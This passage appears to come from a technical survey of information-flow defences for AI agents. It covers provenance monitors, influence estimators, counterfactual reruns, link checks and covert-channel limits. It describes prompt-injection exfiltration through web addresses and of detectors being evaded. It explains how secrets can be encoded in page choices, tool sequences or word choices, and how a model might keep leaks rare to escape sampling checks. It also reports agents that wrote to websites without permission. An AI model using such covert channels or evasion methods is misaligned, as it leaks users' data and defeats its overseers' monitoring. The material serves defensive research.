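The policy in these tests also made an exception for robust declassification, so it would not stop an agent that had read only trusted data from publishing private files by mistake. FLOWSH can run without the exception. Kim and colleagues expect this to require more approvals and reduce the number of tasks an agent completes on its own, but they measured neither effect.

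### Approval fatigue

An approval request protects data only if the person who receives it considers it carefully. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, which the FLOWSH paper cites, reports that users approved about 93% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and paid less attention to each prompt as they saw more of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported an approval rate of 97%.

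Most commands are harmless and users should approve them, so a high approval rate does not prove carelessness. An experiment in the August article gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring, and replaced one prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

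Anthropic published these results to support a product change that gives most approvals to an automated classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were also not working on their own projects and may have been less careful than usual. Even so, the real rate at which people block such commands would have to be several times higher than the measured one before anyone could rely on human review as the main defence.

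This weakens the case for FLOWSH's approval requests, though not for its blocking. The simulated approver never made a mistake, but the testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even before they had seen many prompts. Sending fewer requests would reduce fatigue but might not be enough.

Clearer permission requests might help more. FLOWSH can tell the user which server would receive the data and which protected files would change. That is easier to judge than a line of code. People do object when they understand a question. According to Anthropic, users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans but only 3% of its permission prompts. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether the extra information leads to better decisions.

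### When the record misses a flow

A defence that uses provenance can fail because the record is missing a flow, or because a detector misjudges a complete record. *SoK* (2026), a survey of intrusion detection, similarly distinguishes attackers who delete or falsify records from those who imitate normal behaviour and leave the records accurate. An overseer needs better recording to fix missing or false records, and better analysis to fix a detector's misjudgements.

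Provenance records miss some flows. Bates and colleagues note that Linux Provenance Modules cannot observe covert channels such as the timing of actions or the state of a processor's cache. FLOWSH blocks some other routes by not supporting them. For example, programs in its sandbox cannot directly send DNS lookups, the kind of traffic that carried data out of Agentforce.

Isolating an agent can also hide its activity. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that keeps the agent away from most of the user's files. Corporate customers found that their security software couldn't inspect what happened inside the virtual machine. Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve logs afterwards, but says this is not the same as live monitoring.

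A record may also include the right event but too little detail about it. In another case that Anthropic describes, Claude Cowork could contact only approved addresses, one of which was Anthropic's own service. An outside researcher showed that planted instructions could make Cowork send a user's files to an attacker's account on that service. The proxy checked that the address was approved, but not whose account received the files. Anthropic added a check inside the virtual machine because its servers could not distinguish such a request from any other customer's.

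FLOWSH could have a similar problem, since it gives each server a single label. For instance, it treats all of GitHub as one place, even though some repositories are public and others private. If the policy lists GitHub as a permitted reader of some confidential code, FLOWSH cannot stop an agent from publishing that code in a public repository.

### When a detector misjudges a complete record

Many security researchers use provenance graphs to look for intruders. Their detectors learn what a computer's graph normally looks like and raise an alarm when part of it looks unusual. This approach needs no list of sensitive files, but it depends on an attack looking different from ordinary work.

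In *Sometimes, You Aren't What You Do* (2023), Goyal, Han and colleagues tested five such detectors with more than 100 recorded attacks. They evaded every detector every time by making the attacks resemble normal activity, without changing what the attacks did.

Newer detectors examine individual files and processes instead of large parts of the graph, and they withstand that method much better. *Beyond Nodes vs. Edges* (2026) replayed the 2023 technique against one such detector, which still found every malicious item and raised only slightly more false alarms. *ProvAgent* (2026) reports similarly stable results for another detector of this kind. But both tests used a technique designed for older detectors, and *Beyond Nodes vs. Edges* leaves tests against adaptive attackers to future work.

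In *A Context is Worth a Thousand Lies*, Nasr, Rastogi and Tabiban have since run that kind of test on four other detectors that examine individual items. Their method reduced recall, the share of malicious items that a detector flags, by 59% on average and to zero in the worst case. The number of false alarms barely changed, so a security team would have had little reason to suspect anything. The researchers assumed that the attacker could not tamper with the records, so the detectors misjudged intact records.

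Such evasion would not defeat a rule based on ancestors. The techniques surround an attack with normal-looking activity, which adds edges to the graph but does not remove the path from an outgoing connection to a sensitive file. A monitor that blocks every connection with `code.txt` among its ancestors would still block the attacker's connection. An attacker could instead try to cause false alarms by making harmless files depend on sensitive ones.

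An agent's ordinary work causes the same kind of false alarm. In the running example, the record would contain the same path for all three summaries, so a rule based on ancestors would block them all, as labels do. The operating system can record what went into the model and what came out, but an overseer would have to find out what happened inside the model to tell the summaries apart.

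## Finding out which inputs shaped an output

FIDES gives each output the labels of everything in the model's context, because any token there may have influenced the output. Costa and colleagues call this rule sound but concede that it may be too strict. Over a long task, the rule causes label creep, in which restrictive labels build up until nearly everything the system produces is restricted.

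An organisation can limit label creep by arranging its agents so that fewer of them handle restricted data, or by finding out which inputs actually shaped each output.

### How much system design can help

In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of design using a simulator with no language model. Each task has up to 20 tool calls, some of which need the results of others, and the simulator divides them among 5 to 20 agents. Some calls introduce a sensitive label. An agent that makes one of these calls, or receives or passes on labelled material, keeps the label until the task ends.

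They measure utility loss as the share of tool calls that introduce a sensitive label or run under one. Suppose one agent makes ten calls and reads a confidential file at the third. Calls three to ten count, so the loss is 80%. If a second agent makes five of the later calls and never receives anything from the file, the loss falls to 30%.

The researchers compared nine fixed networks of five agents. A network's density is the share of all possible direct links that exist. The rank correlation between density and utility loss was −0.96, so denser networks almost always lost less utility. In a sparse network, material often has to pass through agents that don't need it, and those agents pick up its label. With four sensitive calls per task, a star-shaped network, where everything goes through a central agent, lost about 5 percentage points more utility than an ideal network with a direct link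 wherever one agent needed another's result.

Using more agents also reduced the loss, as did giving the sensitive calls to a few dedicated agents. But more agents mean more links to monitor. A fully connected network has 10 links with 5 agents and 190 with 20.

Even the ideal network had losses, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that design alone cannot remove them. This follows partly from their measure of loss, which counts the sensitive calls themselves as losses. A task with 10 sensitive calls out of 20 loses at least half its calls in any network. The measure also counts calls that a real policy might have allowed. The simulator is therefore better for ranking designs than for predicting how many real tasks would fail.

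### Answering again from fewer inputs

*Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an output only the labels of the inputs that influenced it. Its system looks for a smaller set of inputs that is enough for the answer, then has the model write the answer again from that set alone.

Suppose an assistant has a press release and a confidential board paper in its context, and someone asks for a product's launch date. If the model answers about as well from the press release alone as from both documents, the system can send the answer based on the press release and label it public. The model wrote that answer without the board paper, so it cannot have copied anything from the paper.

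Siddiqui and colleagues found that, in more than 85% of cases, their approach did better than asking the model to predict the right label for its own output. That alternative is weak, and the figure doesn't measure how often the labels were right.

Searching for a sufficient set takes many model calls. Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RTBAS*, put the cost of an optimised search at 16 to 64 extra calls when there are four to six levels of label. Their own system, also called RTBAS, replaces the search with a single screening step:

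1. A screener predicts which parts of the context the agent's next step depends on.
2. The software joins the labels of those parts.
3. It hides everything with a more restrictive label from the main model.
4. The main model writes the next step. If the policy forbids a tool call under the joined label, the software asks the user.

The researchers built two screeners. One asks a language model to pick out the relevant parts. The other uses attention, the mechanism by which a model gives different weights to earlier tokens as it writes each new one. They trained a small classifier to predict from attention scores whether an output depended on a passage, and it was right 81% of the time on test data.

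The third step limits the damage from the screener's mistakes. If the screener wrongly treats a confidential paragraph as irrelevant, the main model cannot see it, so the task may fail but the paragraph does not leak. Zhong and colleagues conclude that screening mistakes cannot compromise security, which holds for anything the main model would have copied. But the screener has read the secrets, and its choice of label can depend on them. With four possible labels, each choice could carry up to two bits of information about the secrets.

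On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the agent's model, RTBAS stopped every attack that violated its policy. One test case fell outside the policy because the planted instructions were in text labelled as the user's own. Under attack, RTBAS reduced the number of tasks the agent completed by less than 1% with the language-model screener and by 3% with the attention screener. Without attacks, the reductions were 10% and 7.4%.

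The agent performed much worse in the Slack setting. When there was no attack, it completed only 22% of tasks with the language-model screener and 33% with the attention screener. Many of these tasks involve reading an untrusted website and acting on it. Because the action depends on untrusted text, a more accurate screener would not remove the label.

Zhong and colleagues also wrote 37 tests of accidental leaks in shopping, payments and flight booking. A system that always asked the user for confirmation did so unnecessarily in 11 of them. RTBAS with the language-model screener asked unnecessarily in 3 and failed to ask when it should have in 4. When RTBAS fails to ask, it hides the private data and carries on, so the likely result is a failed task instead of a leak. Screening roughly doubled the time and cost of the banking tasks.

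### Measuring influence inside the model

Inputs can influence an output to different degrees, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests "soft" labels that record how much information an output carries about each input. In *GIF* (Geometric Information Flow), Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026) developed a measure of this kind at Columbia University.

A model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. GIF estimates how much the probabilities of the next token would shift if the embeddings of one passage changed slightly. Let U be random noise with variance τ added to the passage's embeddings, and let Y be the next token. The quantity of interest is the mutual information I(U; Y), which is too expensive to compute exactly for a large model. The researchers use this instead:

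GIF = ½ log det(E + τM), where M = JᵀWᵀFWJ.

E is the identity matrix. J describes how the model's internal state responds to changes in the passage, and W turns that state into a score for every possible next token. F = diag(p) − ppᵀ describes how changes in the scores affect the probabilities p. A computer-checked proof shows that

I(U; Y) ≤ GIF + o(τ),

where o(τ) is an error that shrinks faster than τ. For very small changes, GIF therefore does not understate the flow by more than a negligible amount.

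In one of the researchers' examples, an agent screens job applicants, and one CV contains a planted instruction to recommend the candidate at a salary of $200,000. GIF attributes 82 bits of influence on the recommendation to that instruction, 27 to the employer's hiring criteria and 16 to the remaining text. These numbers measure sensitivity to small changes, so a reader of the recommendation could not necessarily recover 82 bits of the CV from it.

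The proof does not cover large changes, such as replacing one secret code with another. This limitation matters most when the model is confident. If only two next tokens are possible, with probabilities p and 1 − p, the matrix F multiplies the measured influence by p(1 − p). That factor is 0.25 when the tokens are equally likely and about 0.0001 when one has a probability of 99.99%. If the assistant in the running example follows the odd-or-even rule with 99.99% confidence, the code alone determines whether it writes "on track" or "on schedule", yet the factor is 2,500 times smaller than when the tokens are equally likely.

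In *Sightline*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) identify this weakness in sensitivity-based methods. It is common in practice. For one in five outputs of Qwen3-8B, all other tokens together had less than 1% of the probability.

The two groups disagree about what a low score proves. Štorek and colleagues describe an agent that rewrote private notes as a public comment, which included a neighbour's name but not a home address. GIF gave the address a score of zero, which they present as certifying that no information flowed from it. Xu and colleagues prove that low sensitivity or low attention cannot certify that an input had no effect. The proofs are compatible because GIF's guarantee concerns tiny changes to the existing text. It does not cover what an overseer wants to know, which is whether a different secret would have changed the output.

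GIF was also less accurate on leaks than on prompt injection. The researchers scored runs using the 50 most influential tokens for each action and measured accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen run that broke the rules scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. GIF averaged 0.91 on AgentDojo, a prompt injection benchmark, but 0.75 on AgentDAM, a benchmark of privacy leaks by web-browsing agents. A reimplementation of RTBAS's attention screener averaged 0.84 and 0.57, respectively. The test also assumed that the overseer already knew which tokens were private or planted.

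GIF can also pick out the most influential passages for a language model to judge. With three highlighted passages, the small model Qwen3-8B could match GPT-5.5 on two prompt-injection benchmarks at less than an eightieth of the cost. The influence scores can come from a model other than the agent's own. A model 200 times smaller gave almost the same results, so an overseer could use GIF with a commercial model whose internals are secret, but an attacker could practise against the same small model.

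Xu and colleagues' tool, Sightline, uses attention instead. They prove that, to a first approximation, an input can affect a transformer's output only through attention. Because models often attend to text they do not use, Sightline learns from annotated examples which attention patterns indicate real use. It sets its threshold to miss a chosen share of real flows. When that share was set to 1%, it missed about 1% and removed 44% to 66% of the unnecessary labels, depending on the model.

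The benefit depends on how many labels are unnecessary. In the programs studied, which call a language model with a filled-in template, only 12% to 14% of inputs had no effect on the output. Removing the labels from about half of those inputs leaves well over 90% of all labels in place. Agents would probably benefit more, because their contexts fill with material from earlier steps.

### Reconstructing flows from logs

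*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, which looks for information flows in the log of an agent's run, without access to the model's internals. It builds a provenance graph of what the agent read, stored and did. The graph persists between sessions, so NeuroTaint can connect a document the agent saved on Monday with a report it wrote on Thursday.

For each sensitive action, such as sending an email, NeuroTaint compares the content of the action with the sources that could have reached it. It looks for a unique marker that it attached to the source, for copied text, and for similar meaning in all or part of the source. If it finds none of these, it prompts a language model to judge whether the agent would still have acted the same way if the source had contained neutral text. This step can detect implicit flows, but its result is a prediction, since NeuroTaint's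 published prompt calls for the model's opinion rather than a new run of the agent.

The researchers built a benchmark of 400 scenarios across 20 software frameworks for agents. Half the scenarios contain a real flow from an untrusted source to a sensitive action.

| System | Real flows detected (of 200) | False alarms (of 200) | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroTaint | 187 | 16 | 0.928 |
| FIDES, as implemented for the test | 108 | 106 | 0.522 |

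The F1 score combines the share of real flows detected with the share of alarms that were correct. The FIDES baseline raised many false alarms because it treated any path from a source to an action as evidence of a flow. It also missed 92 real flows, which is more surprising because such a conservative rule should rarely miss any. Forty of those misses were in four frameworks where the baseline raised no alarms at all, and it also lost track of data between sessions. The result therefore reflects what this implementation covered as well as how good its rule is.

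NeuroTaint raised a false alarm in all 14 scenarios where the output covered the same topic as an untrusted source but did not come from it. Such overlap would be common in an office, where a legitimate project summary naturally resembles the confidential project file. The researchers also exclude attacks that use steganography, which hides messages in harmless-looking content. Because NeuroTaint examines completed runs, it can explain a leak but not stop it.

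### Replacing the secret and running again

An overseer can use the counterfactual test instead of predicting a secret's influence. The overseer repeats the run with an invented code in place of the real one, keeps the random numbers the same, and checks whether the summary changes.

One unchanged summary is only weak evidence that the summary doesn't depend on the input. If it does depend on the input, and each check has probability q of exposing this, then n independent checks all miss it with probability (1 − q)ⁿ.

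| What the overseer is trying to detect | Chance that one check exposes it | Chance that ten checks all miss it | Checks needed for a 99% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The output reveals the last digit | 0.9 | 1 in 10 billion | 2 |
| The output reveals one evenly split bit | 0.5 | 1 in 1,024 | 7 |
| The dependence appears in one run in 1,000 | 0.001 | 99% | about 4,600 |

The last row is the most worrying if the model might work against its overseers, because such a model could keep its leaks rare. Checking every outgoing message would avoid the sampling problem, but with seven replacements per message, the overseer would have to run the task eight times.

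The test can also miss a dependence if the secret appears more than once. If the code is in both a file and an email, replacing one copy may change nothing, because the model can use the other. Xu and colleagues found that a related test, which removes one input at a time, did little better than guessing on duplicated content, with an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.69. So an overseer has to replace every copy, including any that the agent has already summarised, which may mean restarting the task from before the agent first read the code.

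False alarms are also a problem because a different code may slightly shift the probabilities of unrelated words, and one changed word can alter everything after it. If each token in a 300-token summary had a 0.1% chance of changing for this reason, about 26% of harmless summaries would differ from their counterparts. Each difference counts as influence under the strict definition of noninterference, but it may reveal almost nothing useful about the code. Repeating an agent's run also repeats its actions, so the overseer needs simulated tools to avoid sending real emails twice.

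*MELON* (2025) applies the same idea to prompt injection, but replaces the user's request instead of the secret. It runs the agent again with the same tool outputs and a neutral task that normally needs no tools. If the agent still makes a tool call similar to one in the original run, the call probably came from instructions in the tool outputs. This test would not detect accidental leaks or leaks by a model acting on its own, because neither involves planted instructions. It could also miss planted instructions that take effect only in combination with the user's real request.

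### Keeping the secret out of the public run

Secure multi-execution prevents a flow instead of detecting it. In *Noninterference Through Secure Multi-Execution*, Devriese and Piessens (2010) run a program once for each security level. Each run receives only the inputs allowed at its level, and each output channel receives data only from the run at that channel's level.

One example is a malicious script in a webmail page that puts the text of a user's email into the web address of an image, together with a digit that shows whether the email contains "abc". Under secure multi-execution, the public run of the script gets an empty value in place of the email, and only this run can contact the image server. The confidential run can read the email, but its request never leaves the computer.

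Devriese and Piessens prove for a small deterministic language that, under their approach, no secret can affect a public output, even through timing, and that a program that was already secure behaves exactly as before, provided it finishes. Schneider's limit on monitors does not apply because the approach doesn't have to decide whether a particular run leaked. *Transparent IFC Enforcement* (2020) likewise explains that it and related methods change a program's behaviour to make it secure because precise detection is impossible.

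In the running example, the public run would use an invented code, such as 730264, and the partner would receive only that run's summary. The plain summary would not change. The summary with number words would spell out 730264. The odd-or-even rule would produce "on schedule" because 730264 is even, and the partner would learn nothing about the real code.

This protection requires a separate run of the agent, with its own memory, for each group of recipients with different permissions. Somebody also has to identify the secret before the software can replace it. And the public run cannot include a confidential fact that the recipient legitimately needs, such as a sales figure approved for release, unless somebody declassifies it first.

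RTBAS and Siddiqui and colleagues' method resemble secure multi-execution, since they also hide inputs before the model writes the final text. But they examine the secret to decide what to hide, so the choice can reveal something about it. In secure multi-execution, the destination alone determines which inputs each run can use.

### Whether an estimate can replace a guarantee

The case for influence estimates is that strict labels make agents much less useful. In the tests of FIDES, enforcing the policies halved the number of tasks a basic planner completed. Asking the user to approve exceptions helps only if the user reads the requests, and in Anthropic's experiment most people approved even a clearly dangerous command. A good estimate that rarely interrupts the user may therefore give more protection in practice than a guarantee that depends on constant approvals.

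The objection is that an error rate measured on ordinary data is a poor guide to how well a tool will catch an adversary's leaks. Sightline's 1% miss rate is an average, and it holds only if new cases resemble the ones used to set the threshold. An attacker who finds one kind of flow that Sightline misses can use it every time.

None of the accuracy figures for these methods comes from a test against an adaptive attacker, one who knows the defence and adjusts the attack to get past it. The evaluations of RTBAS and GIF used standard benchmark attacks, and NeuroTaint's used prepared scenarios. Adaptive tests can change results considerably, as they did for detectors that search provenance graphs for intruders. Secure multi-execution has no estimator for an attacker to manipulate, but it still depends on correct labels and complete separation between the runs.

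The consequences of a mistake also differ. If GIF or Sightline wrongly gives a secret a low score, the system may release text that the model wrote after seeing the secret, whereas the same mistake in RTBAS means the main model writes without the secret. An organisation worried mainly about accidents could reasonably accept the first error at a known rate, since nobody is searching for the cases the estimator misses. Against prompt injection or an untrustworthy model, it is safer to use estimates only to decide what the model may see before it writes.

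## Information carried by web requests and choices

Once a model has read a secret, an overseer can still limit how much the model's later actions reveal. Web requests are hard to limit because an agent cannot read a page without sending one. The server's operator then learns which address the agent chose from all those it could have loaded.

### Why reading a page also sends data

An agent can leak private data by writing it into a web address and loading that address. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that websites commonly log the addresses that visitors request, so an attacker can read the data in the site's log. FLOWSH therefore counts reading a page as sending data.

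Some access rules forbid posting but treat reading as harmless. OpenAI's agents made more than 15,000 edits to a German-language wiki in 2026, according to *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026). The researchers who found the edits think OpenAI had let the agents only read the web, according to *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* (Satter and Seetharaman). OpenAI acknowledged in a statement that its agents "wrote to several internet sites" and called this misalignment, meaning that the AI did not do what people intended (*OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, Engadget).

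### OpenAI's link check

In January 2026 OpenAI described Safe Url, a check on the addresses that ChatGPT and its agents load. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) explains that the company checks outgoing as well as incoming data because filters on incoming text usually miss the most developed attacks, which are as hard to recognise as a lie. One attack that outside researchers reported in 2025 worked half the time in tests with a particular user request. OpenAI says that its models refuse most attacks, and that Safe Url is for cases where an attack persuades the model.

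The check works like this:

1. A crawler, a program that explores the web by itself, records the addresses of public pages. It has no access to users' conversations, accounts or personal data.
2. When an agent is about to load an address automatically, software checks whether the crawler has recorded exactly that address.
3. If it has, the agent loads the page.
4. If it hasn't, the software either tells the agent to try something else or warns the user, who decides whether to go ahead.

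Suppose planted instructions make the assistant in the running example add the code 482915 to the end of an address. The crawler is very unlikely to have recorded the resulting address, so the agent cannot load it automatically. The same would happen if the assistant encrypted the code first, because the software doesn't look for the code or try to decode anything.

The check tests whether an address is independent of the user's secrets, such as a code. The crawler would have recorded the same addresses whatever the code was, so nobody can have built any of them from it. Data loss prevention (DLP) software would have to recognise the code in the address, which is much harder.

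Some harmless addresses fail the check, such as those of pages too new for the crawler to have found and private links to shared documents. The user then has to judge the request, and may not recognise a disguised code in a long address. ChatGPT seems to make an exception for addresses that the user types, treating them as safe for the rest of the conversation, according to the security blog Embrace The Red's post *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*.

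OpenAI claims only that the check prevents an agent from quietly leaking user data "through the URL itself". The check does not guarantee that a page is truthful or free of planted instructions, that a site won't try to manipulate the user, or that browsing is safe in general.

The check also protects only the products that use it. OpenAI applies it in its Atlas browser and in Deep Research, the agent involved in ShadowLeak. Embrace The Red reports that OpenAI introduced an earlier link check in December 2023 but left it out of the ChatGPT apps for Mac and iPhone, and warns that developers could overlook the new one in the same way.

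### Why a list of trusted sites is weaker

A simpler rule would let agents load any page from a list of well-known sites. OpenAI gives two reasons for not relying on this rule. Many reputable sites have links that forward visitors elsewhere, so a request to a trusted site can end at an attacker's. A short list would also block many ordinary pages, and the frequent warnings would cause approval fatigue.

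A list of trusted sites also does little to limit how much data an address can carry. If an agent may load any address on a trusted site, it can put its own text in part of the address. Fifty characters, each a letter or a digit, allow 36⁵⁰ combinations, or about 258 bits, which is enough for a dozen six-digit codes. Under OpenAI's rule, if the agent adds even one character to a recorded address, the check treats the result as a new address.

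Data sent to a reputable site can still reach an attacker. In the Claude Cowork case, the files went to an attacker's account at an approved Anthropic address.

### How much a choice can carry

OpenAI's check makes the list of permitted addresses independent of the secret, but the agent's choice from that list can still depend on the secret and so leak information about it. Embrace The Red reports that OpenAI's technical paper on the check, *Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents*, acknowledges this leak.

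If an outsider can distinguish N possible outcomes, one choice carries at most log₂ N bits. The limit holds for any secret and any way of choosing. Before the request, the outsider's best guess is right with probability V(S) = max p(s). Afterwards, the probability is

V(S|O) = Σₒ maxₛ p(s) p(o|s) ≤ Σₒ maxₛ p(s) = N × V(S),

because p(o|s) is never more than 1. Seeing one of N outcomes therefore multiplies the chance of a correct guess by at most N, which is a min-entropy leakage of log₂ N bits. Mutual information has the same limit.

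A free choice among 1,024 addresses carries at most 10 bits. Two such choices in order allow 1,024 × 1,024 = 1,048,576 combinations, slightly more than the 1,000,000 possible six-digit codes. In principle, an agent could reveal a six-digit code with two requests, even if neither address contains any part of it.

N is the number of outcomes the outsider can distinguish, which may be smaller than the number of permitted addresses. If the outsider runs only seven of the 1,024 pages and cannot observe requests to the others, there are eight outcomes (a request to one of the seven, or none), which gives 3 bits. An outsider with a large public website can distinguish many more outcomes.

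Timing can increase N. If the outsider can also tell in which second of a minute a request arrived, there are 1,024 × 60 = 61,440 outcomes, and the limit rises from 10 bits to 15.9. To rely on the 10-bit limit, an overseer has to send requests on a fixed schedule.

An agent's choices can leak information even without an attacker. Suppose a company is secretly planning to buy a competitor, and its agent repeatedly loads the competitor's published accounts. Every address passes the link check, but if the requests come from the buyer's own network, the competitor can see from its log that somebody there has become interested. The log_2 N limit applies here too, although a few bits may be enough to reveal the plan.

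### Limiting requests and choices

If an agent makes exactly k requests and can choose any of N addresses each time, there are Nᵏ possible sequences of addresses, so the sequence can carry at most k × log₂ N bits. Halving the number of requests halves this limit, while halving the number of addresses lowers it by only one bit per request. An overseer therefore has to shorten the list of addresses drastically to lower the limit much.

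Embrace The Red suggests preventing an agent from loading the same address twice in one session, or storing each page for a few minutes so that a repeat visit sends no new request. It also notes that requests can arrive out of order, which makes a message harder to read. The following table applies such limits to the six-digit code, assuming that the outsider sees every request but learns nothing from the timing.

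| Addresses | Requests | Other limits | Possible outcomes | Limit in bits | Best chance of guessing the code in one try |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 2 | None | 1,048,576 | 20.0 | 100% |
| 1,024 | 2 | No repeats | 1,047,552 | 20.0 | 100% |
| 1,024 | 1 | None | 1,024 | 10.0 | 0.1% |
| 32 | 2 | None | 1,024 | 10.0 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 6 | None | 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 100% |
| 10 | 6 | No repeats | 151,200 | 17.2 | 15% |
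| 10 | 6 | No repeats, order hidden | 210 | 7.7 | 0.02% |

Banning repeat requests barely limits how much an agent can leak when the list of addresses is long, since an agent with 1,024 addresses rarely needs the same one twice. With ten addresses, the ban helps somewhat, and hiding the order of requests helps far more. But an overseer can shuffle requests only if the agent names all the pages it wants in advance, and agents often have to read one page before they know which to open next.

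Limits on requests also have to apply for as long as the information must stay secret. *Exfiltration of personal information from ChatGPT via prompt injection* (2024) describes an attack on a version of ChatGPT that could open only ten addresses per prompt, which limited the leak to ten characters per prompt. Ten letters or digits can carry about 52 bits, so one prompt would have been enough to leak the six-digit code. The attack could have leaked a longer secret over several prompts, because the count restarted with each one.

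An overseer can sometimes prevent the agent's choice of pages from revealing a secret. If the agent picks its pages before it reads the secret, the choice cannot depend on the secret. If it must pick afterwards from a list of eight, the software can load all eight every time and show the agent only the one it wants. The outsider then sees the same eight requests whatever the agent chose. This takes eight times as many requests and is impractical for a long list. The software could also give the agent stored copies of pages, so that no request reaches the outside site, but the copies may be out of date.

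FLOWSH would avoid these calculations by blocking any request whose label does not permit it, including harmless ones. OpenAI's check lets an agent keep browsing after it has read private data, but the agent leaks a small amount of information each time it chooses a page.

### Restricted answers in FIDES

The same arithmetic applies when the main model in FIDES queries the isolated model about hidden data. The main model specifies the form of the answer, and the software enforces it with constrained decoding, which limits the isolated model to tokens that fit the form. If the form is yes or no, the isolated model can't output a paragraph, even if a planted instruction calls for one.

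Costa and colleagues add the form of the answer to its label and rank the forms by capacity:

yes or no ⊑ one of a fixed list ⊑ free text.

A yes-or-no answer carries at most 1 bit of information, a choice among three options at most 1.6 bits, and a choice among eight at most 3 bits. Free text has no fixed limit. A policy could therefore allow a yes-or-no answer about a confidential file but block a summary of it.

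Repeated questions weaken this protection. Twenty yes-or-no answers, or twenty two-way choices of wording, can identify any six-digit code. Labels alone would not reveal the build-up, because the join of two yes-or-no labels is another yes-or-no label, even though the two answers together can carry 2 bits. A policy that releases such answers also needs to count every question about the same secret, including those from other agents and earlier sessions.

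Capacity limits how many bits an attacker can learn or dictate, but even a few bits can do a lot of harm. One bit can reveal whether a patient's test was positive. An attacker who controls a single yes-or-no answer might get a company to pay a forged invoice.

Counting outcomes also measures the information in the agent's choice of tools, which explicit secrecy leaves out. If an outsider can distinguish ten tools, six calls allow 10⁶ sequences, one for each six-digit code. The leak is limited to what those sequences can encode, but that is enough to reveal an entire six-digit secret.

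### How fast a covert channel leaks

Designers of secure computers faced the same problem long before AI agents existed. Removing every covert channel would have made their systems slow or useless, so they rated each channel by how fast it could leak data and concentrated on the fast ones.

The US Department of Defense set out thresholds in its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985), which security specialists call the Orange Book. To earn the higher ratings, developers had to search for covert channels and measure or estimate the greatest speed of each one. The guidelines classed speeds as follows:

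- Above 100 bits per second, a channel was too fast. Many computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed, and the department did not think a system deserved to be called secure if it could leak data as fast as an ordinary device displayed it.
- Below 1 bit per second, a channel was acceptable in most settings, since removing it could cost a great deal.
- Above 1 bit every ten seconds, the system was to be able to record use of the channel where possible, so that administrators could detect a serious leak.

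How much protection a low speed gives depends on the size of the secret:

| Secret | Size in bits | Time at 100 bits per second | Time at 1 bit per second | Time at 1 bit every ten seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-digit code | 20 | 0.2 seconds | 20 seconds | 3 minutes |
| Encryption key | 128 | 1.3 seconds | 2 minutes | 21 minutes |
| One-megabyte document | 8 million | 22 hours | 93 days | 2.5 years |
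| One-gigabyte database | 8 billion | 2.5 years | 254 years | 2,500 years |

At 1 bit per second, a thief would need 254 years to copy the database but only two minutes to copy the key. A thief who already had an encrypted copy of the database could then use the key to read all of it.

Agents also make slow channels harder to tolerate, even when the files they could leak are large. A language model can pick out the one sentence that matters and send only that, whereas a simple program has to send most of a document because it cannot identify the important parts. "Leeds plant closes in March" has 27 characters, which take 216 bits in an ordinary text file, so an agent sending 1 bit per second could leak the main point of a long board paper in under four minutes.

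An agent that makes one request every ten seconds, with a free choice among 1,024 addresses, can leak up to 1 bit per second, which is the 1985 limit for an acceptable channel. Over a day, it can leak up to 86,400 bits, or nearly 11 kilobytes of text. Slowing the agent down would protect a large database, but not a password, which is short enough to leak even at a low rate.

For a short secret, the overseer needs to limit the total number of bits leaked rather than the rate. Suppose the limit for the six-digit code is 10 bits. An outsider who receives all 10 still has about 977 codes to choose from, and a login page that locks after three wrong attempts would stop the outsider more than 99% of the time. Once agents have used up the 10 bits, the overseer can block further requests from any agent that has read the code or replace the code.

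## Limiting what can be hidden in generated text

An overseer can count the possible outcomes of an agent's requests and yes-or-no answers to cap how much they reveal. An email or chat reply can be worded in far more ways, and anyone who controls the wording can hide a message in it.

### Room for a hidden message

Text from a language model suits steganography, the practice of hiding messages in ordinary-looking content, because several next words are often plausible. Suppose the assistant in the running example has written "The project is on", and the model gives "track" a probability of 50%, "schedule" 30% and "time" 20%. All three read naturally. If a sender and recipient have agreed that "track" means 0 and "schedule" means 1, the choice between them carries one bit of hidden information.

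Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, explain how much a sender can hide without making the text statistically different from honest text. The limit is the entropy of the honest text. In the example, the choice of the next word has an entropy of

0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 1.74 + 0.2 × 2.32 = 1.49 bits.

A position where only one word makes sense adds almost nothing. The best steganographic schemes for language models come close to the limit.

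### Filters that see only the text

A pattern filter needs something fixed to search for, and a private code for choosing words gives it nothing. A perplexity filter instead uses a language model to measure how surprising a text is. If the model gives the n tokens of a text the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

perplexity = 2^(−(1/n) Σ log₂ pᵢ).

Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a language model. If every token had a probability of one half, the text has a perplexity of 2, and gibberish scores far higher. *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* (Karvonen, 2024) proposes filtering output by perplexity as a defence against thieves who try to send out a model's weights, the trained numbers that make up the model.

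The filter works well against a sender that tries to hide as much data as possible. Choosing freely from a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens encodes 17 bits per token, but it produces gibberish that the filter easily catches. The sender therefore has to use fluent text, which carries far fewer bits per token.

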